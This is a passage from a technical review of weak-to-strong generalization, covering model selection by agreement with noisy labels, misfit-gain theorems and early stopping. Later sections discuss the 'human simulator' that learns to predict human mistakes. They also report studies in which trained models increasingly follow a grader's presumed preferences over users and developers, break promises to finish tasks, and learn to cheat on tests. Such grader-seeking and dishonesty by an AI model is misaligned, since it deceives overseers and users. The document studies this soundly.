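If one of the candidates were perfect, a developer could rely on the theorem to find it. Usually all the candidates are imperfect, and then the theorem doesn't guarantee that the one with the highest agreement is the most accurate. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran, 2022) points out that the theorem can't be used to compare two arbitrary classifiers.

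Suppose half of all items belong to class 0 and half to class 1. The supervisor mislabels 40% of class 0 and makes no mistakes on class 1. All the assumptions about the noise hold, and a perfect classifier would reach 80% agreement. Two imperfect candidates do as follows:

| | Right on class 0 | Right on class 1 | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 95% | 80% | 87.5% | 69.5% |
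| Second candidate | 60% | 90% | 75% | 71% |

On class 0, the first candidate agrees with the supervisor on 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 59% of items, and the second on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. The first candidate's 35-point lead in accuracy on this class therefore becomes a 7-point lead in agreement. On class 1, where all labels are right, agreement equals accuracy, so the second candidate keeps its 10-point lead. The developer therefore keeps the second candidate, which is 12.5 points less accurate overall than the first.

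In general, agreement weights a student's accuracy on each class by 1 minus twice the supervisor's error rate on that class. Selecting by agreement therefore favours students that do well where the supervisor is reliable, which is where a developer least needs a better model.

The best match to the labels can also be a less accurate model when the supervisor's error rate depends on difficulty. Suppose the supervisor mislabels 10% of an easy half of the items and 40% of a hard half, at random within each half. A candidate that gets 95% of the easy items and 70% of the hard ones right has 82.5% accuracy and agrees with the supervisor on 70% of all items. A candidate that gets 90% and 80% right is more accurate, at 85%, but agrees with the supervisor on only 69%.

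Toner and Storkey prove that label noise preserves the best choice for every set of candidates and every distribution of data if and only if its error rate is the same everywhere and every wrong label is equally likely. Part of the proof uses data with a single input, so candidates differ only in the label they give it. If the true label is certain, all wrong labels are equally bad, so the weak labels must include each of them equally often. Otherwise, one wrong label would agree with the weak labels more often than another.

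For a particular pair of candidates, much less is enough. Dorner and Hardt show that the expected lead of the better classifier in agreement is

(2r − 1) × B − (2s − 1) × W

where B is the share of items that only the better classifier gets right, W is the share that only the worse one gets right, and r and s are the accuracies of the labels on those two groups. B is larger than W by definition, so if r and s are both above one half, the better classifier leads whenever r is at least as large as s. In the example with easy and hard items, this condition fails because the better candidate's advantage lies among the hard items, where the labels are poor.

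Whether unequal noise harms model selection depends on the candidate models. Toner and Storkey used data with 42% pairwise noise, in which the supervisor confuses each class with one particular other class. When they chose the depth of a decision tree using noisy held-out labels, the chosen tree was 18% less accurate than the best one. But when they trained a neural network on the same data, its accuracy on the noisy labels peaked at almost the same epoch as its true accuracy.

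One of their bounds may explain part of the difference. With pairwise noise and more than two classes, the accuracy lost by selecting on noisy labels is at most

(supervisor's accuracy − best agreement) × e / ((1 − 2e)(1 − e))

At e = 0.42, each point by which the best candidate falls short of the maximum agreement, 58%, allows a loss of up to 4.5 points of accuracy. At e = 0.2, each point short of the maximum allows a loss of only up to 0.4 points. If one of the networks came close to the maximum, choosing by agreement could not have lost much accuracy. Toner and Storkey think their theory does not yet explain why their networks succeeded under unequal noise.

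One study compared stopping training based on noisy labels with stopping based on true labels in 60 settings, covering ten noisy datasets and six loss functions. It reported that noisy stopping did about as well in 93% of them. It used a lenient standard, counting any overlap between the uncertainty ranges of three runs as a match. For example, it counted a match on a set of handwritten characters whose noise varied from item to item, where, with a squared-error loss, noisy stopping averaged 53.9%, with a standard deviation of 27.9 points, and stopping on true labels averaged 75.1%.

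They also raised the noise rate step by step on two datasets. The two ways of stopping gave nearly the same accuracy until a wrong label became the most likely one for some items, and their accuracies diverged immediately after that.

### Noise level and set size in experiments

Forouzesh and colleagues measured how well noisy validation ranks models. They replaced half of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, which left about 55% correct because a random label is sometimes right. They trained four types of network and ranked the models both by agreement with noisy held-out labels and by true test accuracy. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The last column below converts tau into the share of pairs ranked correctly, ignoring ties.

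| Held-out items | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.244 | 62% |
| 128 | 0.458 | 73% |
| 256 | 0.707 | 85% |
| 512 | 0.799 | 90% |
| 1,024 | 0.830 | 92% |
| 2,048 | 0.902 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.956 | 98% |

These errors are uniform and independent of the input, so an unlimited held-out set would rank all the models correctly, and the ranking mistakes in the table come from sampling alone. Even so, about one pair in twelve was in the wrong order with 1,024 items. Neighbouring checkpoints from a single run are usually harder to rank, because they are closer in accuracy than these models, which differed in architecture and training method.

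As an alternative, Forouzesh and colleagues propose susceptibility, which is how much a model's loss on a small batch of randomly labelled items falls after one training step on that batch. They discard the models that fit random labels most readily and rank the others by training accuracy. With ten items, this method gave a tau of 0.792, far above that of noisy validation, but with 10,000 it gave 0.914, slightly below. The comparison is somewhat biased towards their method, because its tau covers only the half of the models that pass the filter. When they varied the noise level, noisy validation fell furthest behind with small sets and high noise, and the two methods were about equal with large sets and low noise.

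A developer can't easily work out in advance how large the held-out set needs to be. Lam and Stork, cited by Forouzesh and colleagues, showed that the number of noisy items worth one clean item depends on both the noise level and the model's true error rate, neither of which the developer knows without true labels.

### A test for dependent errors

If the supervisor's errors are random, a student's agreement with the weak labels is e + (1 − 2e) × a. This is highest for a perfect student, where it equals 1 − e, the supervisor's accuracy. Chen and colleagues derive the same maximum for class-conditional noise. So if a student's held-out agreement exceeds the supervisor's accuracy by more than sampling error, the supervisor's mistakes can't be random in either sense, and the student must be predicting some of them from the input.

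The late checkpoint (89% agreement) and the middle one (77%) fail the test because they agree with their supervisor more often than the supervisor is right (70% of items). The test works only on held-out items, since a student can memorise its training labels.

*TamilEOT* (2026) applies this reasoning to a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished a turn. The test labels are an estimated 97.1% correct, so a model that scored much above 97.1% would have to be agreeing with labelling errors. The best model scores well below that, at 86.13%. The 97.1% estimate is based on 197 clips that one person listened to. A developer who wants to make the same comparison needs a similarly small sample of true labels to estimate the supervisor's accuracy. With 200 true labels and a supervisor that is right 70% of the time, the standard error of that estimate is about 3 percentage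 points.

Passing the test proves little, because a model can pass even when its errors overlap with the supervisor's. The early checkpoint passes with 63% agreement, but a student with its accuracy would agree only 56.8% of the time if the errors were independent. Both candidates in the example with unequal classes are also well below their limit of 80%, yet agreement ranks them in the wrong order. Failing is more informative, and the student models in Burns and colleagues' experiments often failed, agreeing with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right.

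## Why do learnable supervisor mistakes make the criterion fail?

A student scores higher on held-out agreement when it predicts its supervisor's mistakes. We can see how strong this bias is by working out which predictor would score highest.

### The predictor with the highest possible score

On an input x, a predictor that answers k matches the weak label with probability P(w = k | x), the chance that the supervisor answers k to that input. The best predictor therefore always gives the supervisor's most likely answer:

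best(x) = the k with the largest P(w = k | x)

Its agreement is the average of that largest probability over all inputs.

If the supervisor's errors are random and the right answer is still its most likely one, the best predictor of its labels is a student that always gives the right answer. But a fixed model gives the same answer every time it sees the same input, so the best predictor of its labels is the supervisor itself, with 100% agreement. Lang and colleagues build their theory on this case. They point out that when a weaker model or a rule produces the labels, the errors come from inputs that the supervisor always gets wrong, not from an outside process that corrupts the labels.

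Human raters fall in between, since two people may read the same message differently. The best predictor of their labels gives the answer most raters would give, so if most of them miss the sarcasm in a message, it gives the same wrong answer.

Random and systematic errors can also occur together. Suppose a model is right on 80% of items, and a database fault then flips 20% of its labels at random. The developer then gets labels that are right on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of items. A perfect student agrees with these labels 68% of the time, while an exact copy of the model agrees 80% of the time. The student that scores highest therefore ignores the random flips but reproduces all of the model's own mistakes.

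More data does not change which predictor is best. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves a related result about training. In its framework, an estimator trained on weak labels is not consistent, meaning it does not approach the truth as the data grow.

### What keeps a student from copying

Copying a fixed supervisor gives the best score, so a student can improve on the supervisor only if something stops it from copying. Lang and colleagues' film-review rule shows that whether a student can copy its supervisor exactly depends on the kind of student. A student that only weighs individual words can reproduce the rule exactly by putting a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on everything else. It then learns nothing more. The student built on SentenceBERT could not fit the rule exactly.

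Their explanation is that a student corrects mistakes when it can't fit them without making further mistakes. If it gives similar answers to paraphrases of the same review, then copying an error on one review means getting its correctly labelled paraphrases wrong too. They use "expansion" to measure how closely paraphrases link the correctly and wrongly labelled reviews. An expansion of 0.85 means, roughly, that the paraphrases of a given share of the correctly labelled reviews include at least 0.85 times that share of the wrongly labelled ones. They estimated expansion at 0.85 for negative reviews, where the student improved on the rule, and 0.50 for positive reviews, where it did not.

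Suppose "Thank you so much" appears in 60 held-out complaints, all of which the student labels correctly. The supervisor mistook 40 of them for praise and labelled the other 20 correctly. If the student learns to call every message with this phrase praise, it gains 40 matches with the supervisor and loses 20, so its agreement rises by 20 items while its accuracy falls by 60. If the supervisor had misread only 20 of the 60, the same change would have lowered agreement by 20 items. On yes-or-no tasks, agreement therefore favours learning a pattern of mistakes whenever the supervisor is wrong on more than half of the items that fit the pattern.

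In Li and Cai's geometric account of linear students and squared error, a student can represent only some directions, or patterns of prediction, and it inherits only the part of the supervisor's error that lies in them. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two scenarios, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The scenarios differ only in whether the larger error lies in a direction that the student can represent.

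Their formula also tells us what happens when a developer compares a student with a richer one. Take a direction in which the truth has size a and the supervisor's error has size b, so the supervisor's answer has size a + b. A student that can't represent this direction predicts zero there. Its squared error is a², and its squared disagreement with the supervisor is (a + b)². A student that can represent it learns a + b, which gives a squared error of b² and no disagreement. Adding the direction therefore changes the two scores as follows:

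change in true error = b² − a²

change in disagreement = −(a + b)²

The second quantity is never positive, so disagreement with the supervisor never rises as the student becomes richer. But the true error rises whenever the supervisor's error in that direction is larger than the truth.

### Training time as a limit

Even a student that can represent every supervisor mistake may not have learned them all yet. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies networks in which only the last layer trains. The supervisor is a narrow network fitted as well as possible to the truth. The student is infinitely wide and has unlimited data, so it never memorises individual items. It learns each component of the supervisor's answer at its own speed ψ, and by time t it has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−ψt) of that component.

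Suppose the supervisor's answer has two components (the numbers are invented). The first is the truth, with size 1 and speed 1. The second is error, with size 0.5 and speed 0.01, so the supervisor's squared error is 0.25.

| Training time | Squared error against the truth | Squared disagreement with the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.250 |
| 1 | 0.135 | 0.380 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.226 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.034 |
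| 500 | 0.247 | below 0.001 |

At time 5, the student has learned the truth and almost none of the error, but by time 500 it is nearly a copy of the supervisor. Disagreement falls throughout training because every component of the student keeps moving closer to the supervisor. In this model, a developer who selects the checkpoint with the least disagreement would always keep the last one, even with an unlimited held-out set.

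This choice can make the student's error much larger. Oliveira and Paquette prove that if the total size of the truth is 1 and the supervisor's error is 0.1, no stopping time can bring the student's error below 0.1², or 0.01. They also prove that when the truth is a single pattern within the supervisor's capacity, a well-chosen stopping time gets within a constant factor of this limit. Without early stopping, the error goes back to 0.1. Their proofs use an approximation to the random networks, and this approximation closely matched their simulations.

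Even a developer who knew the truth might not find one good stopping time. If the student learns parts of the truth at different speeds, stopping early enough to avoid the supervisor's errors may mean stopping before it has learned the slowest part. Too much training can also harm the nonlinear student in *From Linear to Nonlinear*.

### Experiments with mistakes of different kinds

Burns and colleagues tested whether mistakes that are easier to predict lead to more copying. Their first experiment used a set of science questions called SciQ and a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family. They trained linear probes on the first k of the model's internal features for each question. A probe that uses more features can reproduce any probe that uses fewer, because it can give the extra features zero weight. They trained the supervisors on 10,000 items with true labels, then used them to label another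 13,000 for the students.

They compared three kinds of weak labels:

- **Labels from a smaller probe.** The student could simulate its supervisor perfectly, and it gained little accuracy over it. Its agreement was well above the supervisor's accuracy, so it had learned the supervisor's errors. Agreement still fell short of 100%, probably because the training data were limited and the training method slightly penalised large weights.
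- **Random flips.** The researchers flipped true labels at random until they were as inaccurate as a smaller probe's. The student became much more accurate than its labels.
- **A mixture.** They took the labels of a probe with 300 features and added various amounts of random noise. A student with all the features ended up about as accurate as the 300-feature probe, so it removed the noise and kept the probe's mistakes.

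The mixture gives the result we would expect from the best-predictor formula. The first two cases had equally accurate labels, so a developer can't tell from a supervisor's accuracy how much a student can gain from that supervisor.

The second experiment used whole language models and six sets of labels for each dataset. All six had the same error rate as the weak model, but the errors fell on different items:

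| Type of label | Which items have the wrong label |
|---|---|
| Weak model | Those that the small model gets wrong |
| Random | Items picked by chance |
| Longest prompt | The longest items, in characters |
| Shortest prompt | The shortest items, in characters |
| Ceiling model unsure | Those on which a strong model trained on true labels is least confident |
| Ceiling model confidently right | Those that the same strong model gets right with the most confidence |

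The best-scoring student on the longest-prompt labels would match all of them. To do that, it would have to know the right answer to every question, then give that answer on short questions and the opposite answer on long ones. In the last row, the best-scoring student would be wrong exactly where a strong model is most confident of the right answer.

The performance gap recovered varied widely between the six types. Burns and colleagues also tracked agreement between student and supervisor during training on three datasets. When the errors came from a real weak model, the student often generalised well at first and then began to learn them. When the errors followed an easy pattern, such as falling on the longest prompts, it learned them much sooner. With random errors, generalisation often kept improving throughout training. The confidence loss, the added term that encourages confident predictions,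 reduced the later overfitting to a real weak model's errors.

### Putting the weak label in the prompt

The last experiment made the weak labels as easy as possible to copy. Burns and colleagues added text such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" to every prompt, choosing "correct" or "incorrect" to match the weak model's answer. The task and the student's capability stayed the same, but the student could now read the weak label instead of having to predict it.

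| Training method | Average PGR, original tasks | Average PGR, weak label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| With the confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

Almost all of the improvement over the supervisor disappeared. The confidence loss still helped noticeably on several tasks, so its results vary much more. Real data may contain weaker versions of the same clue, for instance if the labelling software leaves a trace of its decision in the text.

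These experiments measure how different supervisor errors affect training, but none compares the checkpoint that weak labels would select with the one that true labels would select. The paper makes that comparison only for ordinary weak models. The agreement curves are the closest evidence on selection, because they show how soon a student starts to learn the supervisor's errors, after which held-out agreement is misleading. Although nobody measured selection in the prompt experiment, a student that repeats the label in the prompt has 100% held-out agreement, so no student that corrects the supervisor can score higher.

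### The human simulator

A capable model may be able to work out a person's beliefs even though the prompt doesn't state them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions. The developers train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?", using human answers as labels.

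The reporter could learn either of two procedures. A direct translator converts the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Both give the same answers on easy scenes. If a thief tampers with the camera and takes the diamond, the direct translator outputs that it is gone, while the human simulator outputs that it is still there, because a person watching the video would think so.

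The simulator gives the labels that people would give, so any human mistake in the training data or the held-out labels helps it outscore the translator. If the human labels contain no mistakes, the simulator and the translator both score 100%, and held-out agreement can't distinguish them. If people make one predictable mistake on 10,000 held-out questions, the simulator matches all 10,000 labels and the translator matches 9,999.

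Christiano and colleagues focus mostly on the case without mistakes, where the outcome depends on which procedure training finds more easily. The simulator has to model how people reason, while the translator only has to connect the predictor's concepts to human ones, which may be simpler. But as the predictor grows larger and its concepts become less like ours, the translation may become more complicated, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. They say a reliable training method would have to handle this case, but they don't predict that it will happen.

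They are more hopeful about errors in the data. If training already favours the translator, a small enough number of errors won't change that. For example, they expect a reporter that can learn from 10,000 examples to tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000. Selection by held-out agreement has no such tolerance, because nothing in the score favours the translator.

Burns and colleagues warn that copying may be easier to avoid in their experiments than it will be when people supervise stronger models. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, especially if they train on human text. The students in the experiments had no comparable practice at predicting small language models.

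### How many labels it takes to prefer a simulator

A Bayesian calculation gives a sense of how long a natural preference for the truth could hold out. Suppose a learner considers two explanations of the weak labels. The first is that each label is the true answer, flipped at random with probability e. The second is that the label is whatever the supervisor's procedure produces, which predicts every label exactly. On average, each label shifts the odds towards the second explanation by

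−e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) bits

This is 0.88 bits per label if the supervisor is wrong on 30% of items, and 0.08 bits if it is wrong on 1%. Suppose the second explanation takes 10,000 more bits to describe, and the learner halves its initial belief in an explanation for each extra bit. The second explanation then overtakes the first after about 11,000 labels at the 30% error rate and about 124,000 at the 1% rate. A preference for simple explanations delays imitation but can't prevent it if the number of labels keeps growing.

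The calculation assumes that the student has the second explanation available, but a student stronger than its supervisor may not. It may have learned every rule the supervisor uses but have no way to combine them as the supervisor does. A student may need to be far stronger than its supervisor to simulate it exactly. If so, copying should eventually increase as the gap between them widens. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer errors, so their models had not reached such a turning point, if there is one.

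Real fine-tuning is not Bayesian updating, and the figure of 10,000 bits is only an illustration, but the comparison with selection doesn't depend on it. Suppose one candidate simulates the supervisor and another follows the other explanation. The simulator's held-out agreement is 100% and the other candidate's is 1 − e, however much more complicated the simulator is. Selection can therefore undo the protection that a preference for simple explanations gives during training, but only if training has produced a candidate that imitates the supervisor. It therefore matters whether real models learn to anticipate the people and programs that judge them.

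### Do models learn what their graders want?

Recent evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a grader, often automated, scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied four checkpoints from one training run of OpenAI's o3 to find out whether the model does what it believes the grader rewards, even where users or developers want something else. The run was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

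This is hard to observe directly, because both motives lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what people want. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs. They trained one copy of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as blog posts and memos, in which the grader prefers one coding style and the company's leadership prefers another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the two copies behave differently, the difference shows whose preference the model follows.

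Across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader as reinforcement learning went on. This happened whether the documents set the grader against users, the company's leadership or a made-up European law. The results changed much less when the documents set two of those others against each other, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints simply absorb documents better. Højmark and colleagues found that no other confound they checked explained the change. The evidence for the increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

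Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. The figures are the share of runs in which it broke its word:

| What the documents said the grader rewards | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

In the first case, the late checkpoint did what it believed the grader wanted in 87% of runs, compared with 40% for the early checkpoint. In the second case, the rates were 91% and 76%. A developer who chose between the checkpoints by agreement with such a grader would keep the late one whether or not the grader valued honesty.

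The pattern also appears in models other than o3. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b's average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after training that taught it to cheat on tests. For Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's reports on newer models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even though the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training, and suppressing the internal representation of the grader lowered the model's training reward.

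These findings weaken one reason for optimism about the early weak-to-strong experiments, which was that the students had little practice at modelling whoever judged them. Models trained heavily with reinforcement learning do get this practice. But Højmark and colleagues told the model what the grader preferred, whereas a student trained on weak labels has to infer its supervisor's mistakes from the labels. Their results show that a model may act on what it knows about its grader. They don't measure how accurately a model could predict a particular person's errors, or how much of that ability a short round of fine-tuning would bring out.

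## Is a student that disagrees more with its supervisor a better one?

If copying the supervisor holds a student back, a developer might instead keep the student that disagrees with it most. A well-known theorem seems to support this rule. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that, under certain conditions, a student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree.

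The theorem covers tasks where the answer is a number, such as an essay's score, and it defines error as the average squared difference from the true answer. The gain is the supervisor's error minus the student's error. The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's. A developer can measure the misfit without true labels, but measuring the gain requires them, so a reliable link between the two would be very useful.

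### Why the gain is at least the misfit

The theorem has three assumptions:

- The student's class, meaning all the predictors that its training could produce, is convex. For any two predictors in the class, every weighted average of them is also in it. This is true when a developer freezes a large model and trains only a new linear layer on top.
- The class contains the truth.
- Training finds the member of the class that is closest to the supervisor, known as the supervisor's projection onto the class.

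The supervisor itself can be any function at all. Write f for the truth, w for the supervisor's prediction and s for the student's. Expanding the square gives

average of (w − f)² = average of (s − f)² + average of (w − s)² + 2 × average of (w − s)(s − f)

The left side is the supervisor's error, and the first two terms on the right are the student's error and the misfit. The gain is therefore the misfit plus the last term, so we only need to show that the last term can't be negative.

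Move the student a small fraction t of the way towards the truth. The result is still in the class, because the class is convex and contains the truth. Its squared distance from the supervisor is

misfit + 2t × average of (w − s)(s − f) + t² × average of (s − f)²

This can't be smaller than the misfit, because the student was already the closest member of the class. When t is tiny, the t² term is negligible, so the middle term can't be negative either. It follows that

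student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

Charikar and colleagues also prove a version of the inequality for a class that only comes within a squared distance ε of the truth and a student that sees only n weak labels. This version holds up to errors of order √ε and n^(−1/4). Both errors shrink slowly, and making the second ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many labels.

### Comparing students from different classes

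The theorem guarantees the most gain when the misfit is largest, but selection by agreement picks the student with the smallest misfit. The two are compatible if we distinguish choosing a student within a class from choosing between classes.

Suppose the truth is (2, 0, 0) and the supervisor's answer is (3, 1, 1), so the supervisor's squared error is 3. Each student can use only some of the three axes. Training makes it match the supervisor on those axes, and it predicts zero on the others.

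| Axes the student can use | Student's answer | Squared error | Misfit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (3, 0, 0) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| First and second | (3, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | (3, 1, 1) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | (0, 1, 0) | 5 | 10 | −2 |

Within each class, the student reaches the projection by fitting the supervisor, and the theorem depends on this. The first three classes all contain the truth, and for them the gain equals the misfit. The student that fits the supervisor best is therefore the worst of the three, and a developer choosing between them by agreement would keep it.

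Choosing the student with the largest misfit doesn't work either, as the last student shows. Its class leaves out the first axis, where the whole truth lies, so it has both the largest misfit and the largest error. By Li and Cai's formula, leaving out an axis removes the supervisor's squared error there but adds the squared size of any truth there, so the gain is 2 − 4 = −2. A developer who sees only the misfit of 10 can't separate these two effects.

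Even within one class, the projection is not necessarily the best member. A student restricted to the first axis could answer (2, 0, 0), which has no error and a misfit of 3, against the projection's 2. But it could also answer (0, 0, 0), which has an error of 4 and a misfit of 11. The theorem guarantees that the projection is no worse than the supervisor, but it gives no way to find a better member.

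### When the misfit measures a loss

Charikar and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial tasks built from a random neural network. The supervisor used features learned by a two-layer network, and the student used features learned by an eight-layer one. Across 100 tasks, the gain was almost exactly equal to the misfit. The result also held in further tests where the student's class was not convex.

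They then had the better model supervise the worse one. The misfit now matched the student's loss in accuracy instead of its gain. This makes sense because the supervisor's labels were nearly correct, so almost every disagreement was a mistake by the student.

The same reversal happened with the original roles when the networks learned their features from 5 tasks with 250 examples each, instead of 10 tasks with 2,000 each. The deeper network then learned worse features than the shallower one, although it was still more expressive. Misfit measures how far a student has moved from its supervisor, but a developer also has to know which of the two represents the task better.

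A developer could also use the theorem to choose between supervisors. The student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit, so the developer could train one student per supervisor and keep the student for which this difference is smallest. Charikar and colleagues tried this on three sets of molecules, with tasks such as predicting solubility. Their supervisors were eight small transformers with hidden sizes (a measure of width) from 8 to 96.

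| Dataset | Supervisor the rule chose | Resulting student's error | Lowest error of any student | Error with the largest supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipop | 96 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| ESOL | 96 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| FreeSolv | 32 | 5.00 | 3.84 | 4.78 |

The rule found the best student on two of the three datasets, but choosing the largest supervisor would have done as well on those two and slightly better on FreeSolv. Some of the calculated upper limits on the squared error were negative, which is impossible, so the theorem's extra error terms must have been large. The rule also requires the supervisor's true error, so a developer with no true labels can't use it.

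### From numbers to classes

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the theorem to classification. Their proof covers every Bregman divergence, a family of distance-like measures that includes squared error and the KL divergence. For classification it gives

student's cross-entropy ≤ supervisor's cross-entropy − misfit

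Both cross-entropies are measured against the truth. The misfit here is the reverse KL divergence between student and supervisor, which the student has to minimise.

Convexity is harder to satisfy here. If a student is one trained layer whose output is converted to a probability, the average of two students is usually not another student of the same kind. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train k output layers together and average their probabilities, which adds an error term of order 1/√k to the inequality. They used k = 100 in most of their experiments.

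The smallest GPT-2 model supervised three larger ones on four language datasets. On all four, larger students had larger misfit and lower loss on true labels. A developer who chose the student with the smallest misfit would have picked the one with the highest loss on true labels each time.

However, the misfit was larger than the gain. The main reason appears to be that the student's class did not contain the true function, since even students trained on true labels had a noticeable loss. The misfit and the gain matched better when the researchers measured the gain relative to the best student that true labels could produce, but this comparison again needs true labels. The theorem is also about loss, so a larger misfit does not guarantee higher accuracy.

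Xu and colleagues drop the assumptions that the class is convex and contains the truth. They average over the randomness in training both models, which lets them write the remaining error explicitly. For squared error, their result amounts to

gain ≥ misfit − 2 × √(student's error × (misfit − V))

Here V is how much the supervisor's predictions vary across training runs that produce the same student. The misfit can't be smaller than V. If it equals V, the subtracted term is zero and the whole misfit is gain, because the student has averaged out the supervisor's random variation. Any misfit beyond V also increases the subtracted term, so it may come from the student's own mistakes. With one supervisor and one student, a developer can measure the misfit but not V.

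### Stopping early

Stopping time has much the same effect as the choice of class, because a student that stops early has learned only the patterns it learns fastest. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the setting that Oliveira and Paquette use. In this setting, a very wide student could reproduce its narrow supervisor exactly, and only early stopping prevents it from doing so.

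The student follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and learns each component of the supervisor's answer at its own rate. Suppose the truth is a component of size 1 that the student learns at rate 1, and the supervisor's error is a component of size 0.5 that it learns at rate 0.1. At time t, the two squared distances are

error against the truth = e^(−2t) + 0.25 × (1 − e^(−0.1t))²

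distance from the supervisor = e^(−2t) + 0.25 × e^(−0.2t)

| Training time | Squared error against the truth | Squared distance from the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.138 | 0.340 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.186 |
| 3 | 0.019 | 0.140 |
| 4 | 0.028 | 0.113 |
| 30 | 0.226 | 0.001 |

The best time to stop is about 2.7. By time 30, the student's error is 12 times as large as at time 3 and close to the supervisor's error of 0.25. The student's distance from the supervisor keeps falling, so selection by agreement would again choose the last checkpoint. Selection by disagreement would choose the first, at time 1, which is also much worse than the best.

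Early stopping works best when the student learns the truth much faster than it learns the supervisor's error. In the earlier example, where it learned the truth 100 times faster, the student's own error fell to 0.001. If it learns the truth only ten times faster, its own error can't get below 0.0185.

Medvedev and colleagues simulated students with 16,384 units and supervisors with 16 to 256. At the best stopping time, the student's error was about 1.18 times the supervisor's error to the power 1.85. By this formula, a supervisor with an error of 0.2 could produce a student with an error of 0.06. When training continued long enough, the student's error rose back to the supervisor's.

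They also prove a limit on what any stopping time can achieve. If L is the supervisor's squared error, on a scale where always predicting zero scores 1, then

student's error ≥ (√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))² / 4

This also limits how much a developer can lose by running training until the student is a full copy:

| Supervisor's error, and error of a full copy | Lowest error that early stopping could allow | Largest possible loss from copying |
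|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.091 |
| 0.5 | 0.191 | 0.309 |
| 0.9 | 0.646 | 0.254 |

Copying a good supervisor can forfeit over 90% of the reduction needed to bring the error to zero. When the supervisor is very poor, even the best stopping time removes little of the error. The limit holds for any set of features, including pretrained ones, as long as the trained layer starts from zero. It does not apply to a student with a pretrained output layer, because that student may already perform the task better than its supervisor. This can be true of fine-tuned language models, so they may lose more by copying.

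Oliveira and Paquette show that the limit can be unattainable when the truth has several components that need different stopping times. In one of their examples, with inputs of dimension d, the truth has a large component and a much smaller one that the student learns more slowly. The supervisor's error is of order d^(−3). The best stopping time would reduce the student's error to order d^(−6) if the large component were the whole truth, but with both present it reduces the error only to order d^(−5). If part of the truth is too complex for the supervisor to represent, the student can't recover that part at any stopping time.

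### Why agreement can peak before the end

With unlimited data, the student's distance from the supervisor never rises in this model. A real student has a finite training set, so it also learns patterns that hold among the training items only by chance. These patterns move its predictions on held-out items away from both the truth and the supervisor.

If the example also includes a chance pattern of size 0.5 and rate 0.1, unrelated to either the truth or the supervisor's error, both distances increase by 0.25 × (1 − e^(−0.1t))².

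| Training time | Squared error against the truth | Squared distance from the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.140 | 0.342 |
| 2 | 0.035 | 0.194 |
| 3 | 0.036 | 0.156 |
| 4 | 0.055 | 0.140 |
| 7 | 0.127 | 0.125 |
| 30 | 0.451 | 0.226 |

The distance from the supervisor now reaches its lowest point at about time 7, where memorising chance patterns starts to increase the distance more than copying the supervisor reduces it. Selecting by agreement therefore avoids the last checkpoint, which is much worse than the supervisor, but it still stops too late. The student's error is lowest at about time 2.4, at 0.031, and by time 7 it is four times as large.

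This delay is not peculiar to the numbers. For squared error,

error against the truth − distance from the supervisor = constant + 2 × average of s(w − f)

The average on the right measures how strongly the student's predictions align with the supervisor's error. If it is still growing when the true error is lowest, the student's distance from the supervisor must still be falling, so agreement keeps improving past the best checkpoint, even with an unlimited held-out set. A peak in agreement is a sign of memorisation, and by then the student has usually also copied some of the supervisor's mistakes.

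### How many weak labels are too many?

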